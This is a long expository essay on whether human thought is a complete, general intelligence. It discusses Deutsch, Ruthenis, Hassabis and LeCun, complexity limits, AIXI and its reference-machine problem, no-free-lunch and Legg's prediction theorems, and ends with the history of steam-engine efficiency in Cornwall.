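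There are some questions that neither machine can answer. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a program, called H. They could then write another, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. A bigger computer wouldn't help, because the proof does not depend on the computer's size.

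### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, believes that human thought passed a threshold like Turing's. In Nat Eliason's extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls such an event a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system becomes able to do everything in some field. His example is written numbers. If each symbol has a fixed value, there is always a highest symbol, and anyone who needs larger numbers must repeat it or invent another. Once a digit's value depends on its position, ten digits are enough to write any number.

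Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. In *David Deutsch*, a January 2022 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divided the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that brains are Turing-complete, so they are limited only by speed and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

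Some ideas might still need a special kind of brain. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials may understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special organ of insight would still have to work by processing signals. An artificial device that computed which signals to send could do the same job, and a person who lacked the organ could have the device fitted. He concludes that no mind, alien or artificial, can understand anything that humans in principle cannot.

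This conclusion rules out less than it seems to, because the "human" in it may have any amount of extra equipment. A reviewer of the book at Fourmilab, the programmer John Walker's website, agrees that people can in principle explain everything, but counts "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the means they could use. If descendants who transcend us count as our tools, the claim is compatible with almost any gap between them and us. Deutsch doesn't object to scaling either. On his account, a human kind of mind with a million times our speed and memory would get much further than we do, although we could understand whatever it found if we had the same equipment.

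The step from hardware to software is the harder part of the argument. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could alter it neuron by neuron. By his own account, an ape has nearly all the hardware it needs to understand quantum mechanics but cannot do so because it lacks the right program. Turing's proof is about hardware, so it does not rule out a program better than the human one.

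Deutsch's defenders can answer that people, unlike apes, install new programs in themselves. Nobody is born with algebra or written language, and if people can acquire every other way of thinking too, human thought is already complete. This is the best case for completeness, but it depends on what acquiring a way of thinking involves. A patient person with a pencil can follow the rules of any program, but one of Deutsch's own examples suggests that this would not by itself make the person understand what the program's author understood.

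Deutsch discussed the example with Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II*. A network of dominoes can test whether a number is prime, with one domino left standing if it is. Someone who tracked every collision could predict that this domino would never fall without learning anything about prime numbers, even though it stays up because the number is prime. Deutsch uses the example to argue that predicting something is not the same as explaining it. But the same person could work through every step in the brain of one of Rees's extraterrestrials and predict what it would say next without understanding any of it. If Deutsch's distinction holds, being able to compute everything does not mean being able to understand everything.

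Patel challenged the claim by asking whether everybody has this universal ability. He said that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and that such people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, the obstacle is software, meaning culture, knowledge and interest. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing in his brain prevents him. The US government's 1992 survey slightly supports Deutsch's answer, since about a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants, many of them still learning English.

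Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond, without knowing it, to some trait that twins share and that researchers have never thought to measure. That is possible, but genetic studies of intelligence make it unlikely to explain the whole effect. Deutsch can also concede the point without giving up much, because he accepts that some software is inborn but says it can still be changed. His claim then no longer predicts who will learn what within a lifetime.

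### Ruthenis's jump

Thane Ruthenis starts from the same threshold as Deutsch but reaches a forecast that sounds like the opposite. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he bases his view that general intelligence is either present or absent on an analogy with Turing-completeness. A system that falls even just short of Turing-completeness can never do some of the computations that a Turing-complete system can. His other analogy is probability theory, in which a few reasonable requirements leave only one consistent set of rules for reasoning under uncertainty. He uses the two analogies to make it plausible that an ability can be all or nothing, and that there can be only one way to have it.

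Ruthenis argues that people have this ability because they can build a model of any mathematical object and then treat the model as a single thing. For example, they can treat a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. This lets them think within the limits of a small working memory, which they can extend with pen and paper. He argues that any mind in the real world would need the same ability, because the world is too large to fit inside it and the next level of description may follow rules quite unlike the last. He therefore agrees with Deutsch that only size can put something beyond human comprehension.

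Ruthenis infers from this that a machine's abilities will leap once it becomes general. The leap need not come at once, just as people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities. But he fears the delay for a machine could be very short. Developers may already be giving their systems far more computing power than general intelligence requires. If so, the first system to become general could go from below the human level to far above it in a few steps of a single training run.

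Deutsch and Ruthenis could both be right. Deutsch's conclusion is about what a mind could understand with unlimited time and memory, while Ruthenis's forecast is about what a mind will achieve with the time and memory it has. If both are right, machines would outclass us in practice, but we could in principle follow every thought they had.

The analogy with computers, however, does not support the leap. An early commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out that Turing-completeness is an extremely low threshold and that there is none above it, so machine minds might have crossed the equivalent line long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of 1995. That year Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised network of this type is Turing-complete, but no leap in ability followed. There was no leap when Zuse switched on the Z3 either. Computers became more capable over the next eighty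 years through faster and larger machines and better programs.

Ruthenis therefore needs a property other than Turing-completeness, such as the ability to form new abstractions, and a reason to think it doesn't come in degrees. Evidence from animals suggests that it might come in degrees. Patel told Deutsch about a cat that climbs on a worktop and leaps at a door handle, which it has never seen another cat do. To Patel, this looked like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch attributed it to an elaborate inborn program, and contrasted the cat with a dog stuck in a bush. He said the dog can only shake itself because dogs have no notion of temporarily making things worse to get out.

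Dogs can learn to solve a problem by watching a person solve it. In 2001 Péter Pongrácz and colleagues put food behind a V-shaped fence, so that dogs had to walk away from the food to reach it. Dogs left to themselves had not clearly improved after six attempts, much as Deutsch would expect, but those that watched a person walk round the fence improved within two or three. This looks more like a small amount of flexible thought than none, though it is far simpler than understanding physics.

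Ruthenis said that if there were no general ability, he would expect to see that octopuses often did things that helped them but made no sense to us. In fact, we can always work out why an animal's plan succeeds. This is good evidence that human thought can account for whatever octopuses do, but it doesn't show that human thought is the highest kind. A chimpanzee that understood every trick of a mouse would have the same grounds for thinking its own thought complete. And if some pattern in the world were beyond us, we would probably attribute it to chance.

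### Eight modes of thought

Bernard Jennings also argues that human thought is complete, but he tries to list the kinds of thought rather than appealing to computers. In a little-known paper, which he also summarised on an internet forum, he defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, for instance when information is missing or goals conflict. He claims that a mind can do this in exactly eight ways, and that it reaches a ceiling once it has tuned all eight as well as possible. In his view, machines with more speed and memory would be "super-equipped" but would have the same operations as we do.

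The argument depends on the list of eight modes being exhaustive. Jennings derives the list from three types of constraint (on resources, information and structure) and four mechanisms for dealing with them. That makes twelve combinations, and his summary of the argument gives no reason for discarding four of them. He also challenges critics to describe a ninth mode, but we should expect them to fail whether there is no ninth mode or there is one that human minds lack.

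Even a complete list of the operations of thought would not limit how well a mind could think. In standard logic, for example, Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that a small set of rules is enough to derive everything that follows from any set of axioms. A student can learn those rules in a term, but mathematicians still differ enormously in what they can prove, because the skill lies in choosing which rule to apply to what, thousands of times in a row. If human thought consisted of eight operations, another mind could use the same eight and choose among them far better than we do.

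### LeCun, Hassabis and the tiny sliver

The comparison with Turing's machine was also central to the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025. LeCun had called human generality an illusion, and Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, by which Hassabis meant good performance on everything at once. Hassabis conceded, The Decoder reported, that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains can in principle learn anything computable because they are "approximate Turing Machines", a description he also applied to large AI models. When LeCun remarked that people are bad at chess, Hassabis answered that it is amazing they could invent chess at all, or build a Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

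The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence for Hassabis's view than the Turing machine is, because his claim is about what a system can "learn", and Turing-completeness concerns only what it can run. In Rule 110, the simplest known Turing-complete system, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour at the next step depends only on its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. The row can run any program if someone sets up the right starting pattern, including whatever program would amount to a mind, but it cannot find that program for itself. A learner has to find good programs among a vast number of bad ones, and Turing-complete systems such as Rule 110 and a physicist can differ greatly in their ability to do this.

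LeCun's side put its reply in writing in February 2026. Goldfeder and colleagues think it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, but their main objection is that it would not matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Humans can think only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no verdict on every possible set of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^50 such sets, about 1.1 × 10^15, and an arbitrary rule must specify a verdict for each, which takes 2^50 bits of memory. If a brain could store ten bits in each of its roughly 100 trillion connections, it would have 10^15 bits, too few to hold most of these rules.

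Other minds would find these rules nearly as unthinkable. Each further question doubles the memory that an arbitrary rule requires, so a mind with a thousand trillion times our memory could handle only about 99 questions. By this measure, a superintelligence could also think only a tiny fraction of the rules, and would hardly differ from us. Neither of us would miss much, since almost all of these rules have no pattern and amount to long lists of coin tosses.

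The count thus refutes the claim that people can master every function, but Hassabis had not made that claim. It doesn't show that people are confined to the tasks evolution prepared them for. To show that, LeCun and his colleagues would need to find useful, patterned problems that other systems can solve well and people cannot learn to. Chess is one such problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues also use it, pointing out that a program far stronger than Carlsen is not difficult to write today.

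### Computable but out of reach

All these arguments for completeness use the phrase "in principle", which sets aside how long the thinking would take. Suppose a computer performs 10^15 operations in a second. A person with pencil and paper who did one operation a second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about 32 million years to follow what the computer did in that second. The whole human population could do it in about 35 hours, but only if the work could be split evenly into eight billion parts. Most reasoning can't be split this way, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

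Deutsch would either have a computer do the work or build it into the person. The first is easy, but the user gets an answer without having had the thoughts that led to it. The second would require joining the computer to the brain so closely that its steps became part of the person's own thinking, and nobody knows how to do that. Patel also objected to the idea that people can expand their speed and memory easily and without limit, though he set this objection aside for later. A machine mind could gain more of both by moving to a larger computer.

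But faster hardware soon stops helping with some problems, whatever a mind is made of. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and a computer checking 10^15 routes a second could check them all in a minute. For 30 cities it would need 140 million years.

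In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method, which builds up the best route from the best routes through smaller groups of cities. It needs roughly *n*² × 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, so the same computer would solve the problem for 30 cities in about a thousandth of a second. This improvement came from intelligence, and no increase in speed could have matched it. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, roughly doubling with each added city. A hundred cities would take 400 billion years, about 30 times the age of the universe, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

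P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked that quickly. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If the classes differ, no method can quickly solve every case of the travelling salesman problem. As the blogger reggieraye writes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, this would hold "for every possible reasoner". Scheduling and optimal planning pose the same difficulty. For some problems, the proof already exists. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that for chess on boards of any size, the time needed to find perfect play must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

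Quantum computers complicate the claim that better machines add only speed. They compute no function that an ordinary computer cannot, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially longer for certain tasks, such as finding the prime factors of very large numbers. A task that takes a quantum computer an afternoon could therefore take an ordinary one longer than the universe has existed. This gain comes from a new way of computing rather than from more ordinary computing power. A mind could likewise be complete in Deutsch's sense and still gain enormously from a better design. Most specialists doubt that even quantum computers could solve the travelling salesman problem efficiently in general.

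These limits apply to the hardest cases and to perfect answers. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues completed a proof that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, a problem with features that their methods could exploit. For everyday delivery rounds, quick methods usually find routes within a few per cent of the best, so even a superhuman planner could shorten these routes only slightly. Where quick methods do badly, there may be much more room for improvement, but a mind can use it only by finding a pattern that others have missed. The limits that complexity theory places on search do not depend on human ability.

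### Truths that may be closed to us

A particular kind of mind may be unable to understand some things, even with unlimited time. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is "queerer than we can suppose". Deutsch quotes this line in Eliason's extracts to dispute it. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for such limits in 1989. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of it. Monkeys are closed to electrons, and McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

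He argues that we know consciousness by looking inward, which tells us nothing about neurons, and know the brain through our senses, which show us tissue and electrical activity but never an experience. We can't infer the link between them from what we observe in the brain, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. He still considers the link a natural property, one that a mind with other faculties might find obvious.

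Patel put a claim of this type to Deutsch, who admitted that no experiment could prove it wrong. He objected that it is a bad explanation because one could say the same about anything, for example that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and was now reciting a prepared script. Anyone who calls something impossible must explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable questions, such as whether any given program will stop, but Deutsch thinks that even these do not put nature beyond understanding. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, we could not always calculate its value, but we could write the function down and study its properties.

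The objection works against Haldane and Rees, who offer only a suspicion, but not against McGinn, who explains why the link should be out of reach. A different reply to McGinn is that his last step fits the history of science badly. Physicists arrived at fields and curved space, which nobody can perceive, by inventing concepts freely and keeping the ones that worked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that the comparison with monkeys fails, because a monkey cannot ask about electrons, while we can ask about consciousness. Being able to ask a question shows that we have some of the abilities needed to understand the answer, though not necessarily all of them.

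At least one mathematical truth has a proof that no person can take in. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² must all have the same colour. This can be avoided if the numbers stop at 7,824. The proof filled 200 terabytes, which would take someone reading twenty characters a second more than 300,000 years. Jennings maintains that a result nobody could explain to us would be noise rather than intelligence, but other programs have checked this proof and found it correct.

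Deutsch could cite this case in support of his view. Mathematicians understand the question, the method and every step, and the proof is simply too long for them to follow in full. But they do not know why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at another number. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, one too long for a human mind to hold together, or none beyond the 200 terabytes of cases. Someone who has failed to find an explanation has no general way to tell which of these is true, and the same applies to consciousness and every other question that has not yet been explained.

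## AIXI, a mathematical agent meant to succeed everywhere

A Turing-complete machine can run any program, but that ability doesn't help it find a good one. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how a learner with unlimited computing power would make the best predictions, and around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. He called the agent AIXI, after the Greek letter xi, which stands for Solomonoff's probabilities in the equations. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. The agent is only theoretical, but it shows what a single design for every task would look like with unlimited computing power.

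### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The environment could be a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. AIXI's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a set number of turns. If it knew exactly how the environment worked, it could compare all courses of action and take the best. Since it doesn't, it goes through these steps at every turn:

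1. List every program that could be producing the observations and rewards. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment.
2. Discard the programs that conflict with what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
4. Take every possible policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after anything that might happen. Work out the future reward it would earn under each remaining program, multiply by the program's weight, and add up the results.
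5. Carry out the first action of the policy with the highest total, and start again.

In symbols, AIXI picks the policy *p* that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × V(*p*, *q*). The sum runs over all programs *q* that fit the history, and V is the future reward that *p* would earn if *q* were the environment.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both answers fit the evidence, so the only reason to prefer 10 is that the rule behind it is simpler.

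AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. Suppose it has always pulled the left of two levers, has received one coin each time, and has ten turns left. Suppose also that only two programs fit this history. In the shorter one, the right lever pays nothing. In the other, which is two bits longer, the right lever pays five coins. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80 percent likely. Staying with the left lever would bring ten coins. Trying the right one first, and returning to the left if it pays nothing, would bring nine coins with a probability of 80 percent and fifty with a probability of 20 percent. That averages 17.2 coins, so AIXI tries the right lever.

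### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn this theory into a measure of intelligence. They started from an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and took the range to be every environment that a computer could simulate. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

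Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all those environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a few instructions can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter again give more weight to the simpler ones.

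By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very little intelligence, because it fails in almost every environment except chess. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, because it can learn, for example, that it gets a reward only by alternating between two actions. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open, but suspect it may not be much higher than that of some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for our own senses.

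The measure depends on how quickly an agent learns from experience but not on how much computing it uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises the quantity that the formula measures. It is a single design that follows the same rule everywhere, and more speed or memory would not improve it because its definition already allows unlimited amounts of both. But the score is a weighted average across tasks, and other agents can beat AIXI at particular ones. A chess program would win their first game, before AIXI had learnt the rules. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first move determines whether an agent gets a reward every turn for ever or none at all. The right move in one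 world is the wrong move in the other, so no agent can do well in both.

AIXI also gives the compact hypothesis less support than its one-line formula suggests. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* denies that AIXI is compact, even though its description is short. The programs AIXI uses include every narrow method anyone could write, so one could equally call it an ensemble of all possible specialists. The compact hypothesis also requires a single, efficient method, and AIXI is extremely inefficient.

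### Why nobody can build it

To discard the programs that conflict with its history, AIXI has to find out what every program would have produced. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no general method can recognise them. So no computer can run AIXI, however fast it is.

Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run, called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. He shows that it is at least as intelligent, in his sense, as any other agent within the same limits. But it takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps to choose each action. A program of 100 bits is only as long as about twelve letters of text, yet there are some 10^30 programs of that length, and a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years to run each of them for a single step. As with the travelling salesman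 problem, a much faster computer would barely help, so the design with the highest theoretical intelligence is one of the hardest to scale.

Useful approximations of AIXI have to give up most of its generality. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man from rewards alone, without being told the rules. To make this feasible, they considered only a limited family of hypotheses, which predict the next event from the most recent ones, and sampled possible futures. The universal intelligence measure also has to be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it unsuitable for testing real agents directly and estimate it from a sample of randomly generated environments.

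### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. AIXI uses the language of a particular universal Turing machine, called the reference machine. Choosing another reference machine changes the length of any shortest program by no more than the length of a translator between the two. For prediction alone, this hardly matters, because a different reference machine can add only a limited number of mistakes.

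Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that acting offers no such protection. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives a large weight to one particular world. As long as AIXI does nothing, this world behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect, but after any other action it never pays a reward again. AIXI then does nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from that either. It never learns that other actions wouldn't end its rewards, because it never tries one. In a task that pays for each correctly predicted digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a reference machine of this kind can make AIXI get only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

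Such an AIXI can score almost as low on Legg and Hutter's measure as any agent could. A badly chosen reference machine can also give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single scores applies here. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that does not begin with an arbitrary machine. Requiring short translators isn't enough, because a bad machine that needs only ten extra bits to run any ordinary program can still make AIXI obey the threat whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

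More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore designed a variant of AIXI that keeps exploring, and its average performance approaches the best still available to it, whatever the reference machine. But it takes actions that it predicts will very probably be harmful or dangerous, and it may get stuck in a situation where even the best available performance is poor.

AIXI is therefore a family of agents that share one rule but differ in their initial assumptions, and some do worse than chance. Hutter had presented his theory as free of adjustable parameters, but in 2015 he and Leike concluded that it depends on the choice of machine. Animals also have initial assumptions, but evolution has removed the most disastrous ones.

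### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is a broader objection to any general learner. Suppose mushrooms are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, which makes four kinds. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules for which kinds are edible. A learner knows the truth about three kinds and has to guess the fourth. Exactly two of the 16 rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the fourth kind. If all the rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time. Someone who has seen three poisonous kinds and expects the fourth to be poisonous does no better than someone who expects it to be edible.

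David Wolpert proved a general version of this for learning in 1996, and a year later he and William Macready published one for search. In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, cited the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite it, and conclude that nobody could meet Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires strong performance on everything computable.

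But the example depends on all 16 rules being equally likely. Suppose instead that "all poisonous" and "all edible" each have a probability of one in four, and the other 14 rules share the remaining half equally. After three poisonous kinds, the fourth then has a 7 in 8 chance of being poisonous, so a learner who expects the pattern to continue does much better than one who doesn't. For search, the theorem holds exactly only if shuffling the possible solutions leaves every problem as likely as before. The world doesn't meet that condition, since shuffling the dots of a photograph would produce an image that no camera is likely to record.

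MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses coin tosses to show how some learners can be more general than others. A learner that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is right only about coins with that bias. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), soon does nearly as well on those coins and can also learn any other bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about a two-thirds chance. But if a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule only learns that heads comes up a third of the time, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each toss. Solomonoff's method would find patterns that people miss. If the coin is fair, every learner except the first can do nearly as well as someone who assumed so from the start.

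The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. If it ruled out general learning in our world, it would rule out our success at medicine and algebra. It therefore can't show that humans are at a limit machines will share, or that machines must specialise more than we do.

The theorem may still matter in a world with patterns. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* mentions a result that the theorem holds approximately even when its exact condition fails. The author leans towards the ensemble hypothesis because the brain has specialised circuits, but concedes that evolution may have been unable to get from many methods to one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Their weights are an assumption about which worlds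 are likely, and mathematics alone cannot justify it.

### How complex a general predictor must be

A general learner is possible in a world with patterns, but a simple one may not be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

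Each of these programs has a sequence it never learns. Each digit of that sequence is the opposite of the one the program predicts from the digits before it, so the program gets every digit wrong. The program and a few extra instructions are enough to generate the sequence, so a 1,000-bit program always fails on some sequence whose complexity is at most slightly more than 1,000 bits. Any program able to learn every sequence up to a complexity of *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits itself. Legg also proved that slightly more than that is enough. Solomonoff's method is exempt from this result only because no computer can run it.

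The theorem also covers agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict the rewards. Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular program has this power. Anyone trying to build very general predictors would eventually have to rely on experiment.

A simple design might still learn everything if it could acquire its complexity from data. The brain appears to do this. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, far too few to specify every connection between neurons, so much of the detail must come from elsewhere. Legg's theorem permits a simple program to become a complex predictor, but only with information from a source other than the sequence it is predicting. His programs already have unlimited data from the sequence, and they fail because it is built to defeat whatever they learn from it. The outside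 information would also have to be the right information. The predictor in Legg's proof requires the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on producing digits for ever, which no general method can compute.

Legg proved that one short program can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, and that this limit could be far higher. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are therefore practically impossible to compute. If nature doesn't produce them, a simple learner could in principle learn every exact pattern in nature.

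Legg's short program is slow because, after seeing *n* digits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. After 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to predict the next one. These theorems don't settle whether a method can be both fast and general. That depends on how easily a learner can find the patterns of our particular world.

Legg's argument also works if complexity includes computing time. A predictor that has one second to choose each digit will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more than a second per digit to generate. An opponent with a copy of the predictor and a faster computer could exploit this in any guessing game by computing each prediction and doing the opposite. So no predictor that a computer can run is the best, because for each one there is a sequence that it never learns and that an only slightly more complex predictor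 predicts perfectly.

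## The steam engine and other analogies from engineering

The steam engine is a better case than AIXI for studying how far a real design improves when people work on it for generations, because nobody can build AIXI. Unlike Grace's rocket cars, which are imaginary, the engine has a recorded history, because the mine owners who paid for its coal wanted to know what they had gained from each change. People who argue about intelligence usually prefer simpler comparisons, with cranes, dragsters or compilers, and the engine's history helps to show where those comparisons are mistaken.

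### From Newcomen to the Cornish engines

Thomas Newcomen's first successful engine started pumping water out of a mine near Dudley Castle, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam to leave a near-vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* gives its rate as 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons of water 153 feet, which works out at about 5.5 horsepower.

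Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. A bushel of Welsh coal weighed 94 pounds, according to Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers*, and held enough energy to raise roughly a billion pounds by one foot. An engine with a duty of ten million therefore turned about 1 percent of the coal's energy into useful work.

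| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's design, average of 15 near Newcastle | 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton | 1774 | 9.1 | 0.9% |
| Watt's design, average of 17 in Cornwall | 1793 | 19.6 | 2% |
| Cornish engines, average | mid-1800s | 60 | 6% |
| Cornish engines, best | about 1840 | 90 | 9% |

The engineer John Smeaton calculated the 1769 average, which appears in William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). He then experimented on a small engine, changing one thing at a time, and used the results to build a large one at Long Benton colliery. Its duty was about twice that of the engine it replaced, which had a duty of 4.6 million according to *Long Benton Colliery* in Grace's Guide. The old engine must have been poor, because Pole estimates the usual gain from Smeaton's improvements at 40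 or 50 percent. Smeaton's engine worked on the same principle as Newcomen's, with better proportions and workmanship.

In Newcomen's engine, a jet of water cooled the cylinder at every stroke, so much of the next steam condensed on the cold metal before it could fill the space. James Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, a solution he patented in 1769. His engines averaged 17 to 20 million, nearly three times the 7 million that he and his partner Matthew Boulton had agreed with the Cornish miners as the standard for older engines. Customers paid according to how far an engine exceeded this standard. Some later complained that it left out Smeaton's improvements and so exaggerated Watt's. Pole reports that Smeaton himself judged that Watt's engines did twice the work of his own for the same coal.

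Smeaton also asked for permission to fit separate condensers to his existing engines. An owner might therefore add the most important design change in the engine's history to an old machine, so the distinction between a new design and a better version of the old one is less clear than it sounds.

The Cornish gains are even harder to classify. Engineers in Cornwall used steam at higher pressure and closed the valve early in the stroke, letting the expanding steam push the piston the rest of the way. Suppose an engine does one unit of work when steam enters the cylinder for the whole stroke. If the valve closes after a quarter of the stroke, the engine uses a quarter of the steam but still does about 0.6 units of work, provided the pressure falls in proportion as the steam expands. That is 2.4 times as much work per pound of steam. Watt had known the principle, but his low-pressure steam exerted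 little force once it expanded. Expansion became valuable only after stronger boilers and many small adjustments, such as insulating the hot parts.

The average rose from 7 million for the older engines to 60 million. Smeaton's refinements account for a factor of about 1.5, Watt's condenser for 2, and Cornish practice for 3. Cornwall's long series of adjustments therefore added more than Watt's invention, which shows how much better engineering can improve a working design. These gains were not scaling in the strict sense, since they did not come mainly from making the engines larger or faster.

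### How the Cornish engineers improved without a theory

Cornwall has no coal, so its mines had to ship it from Wales. In 1811 the mine owners began paying for a monthly report on the duty (fuel efficiency), construction and operation of the county's pumping engines. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, compiled it, and it became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. In *Data for engineering design*, the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari considers it an example of "collective invention", in which competing firms share what they have built and how well it works.

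Cornish engineers largely stopped taking out patents. Cornwall accounted for 9.4 percent of British steam-engine patents up to 1812, but only 0.9 percent from 1813 to 1852, when its engines improved most. James Sims patented a new engine in 1841, and mine owners mostly avoided it because of the patent, even though one engine of this design ranked second in the *Reporter*. Duty rose quickly from 1811 until about 1846, after which further work brought smaller and smaller gains.

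The engineers had no theory to guide them and could not explain why high-pressure steam saved so much coal. They still thought of the engine as driven by vapour pressure, not as a machine that turns heat into work. They worked by comparing the engines in the reports, copying the best and trying small changes. Nuvolari argues that pooling results helped them see which features were worth pursuing, since boilers, pressure and pumps all affected performance and no single firm had enough engines to separate their effects.

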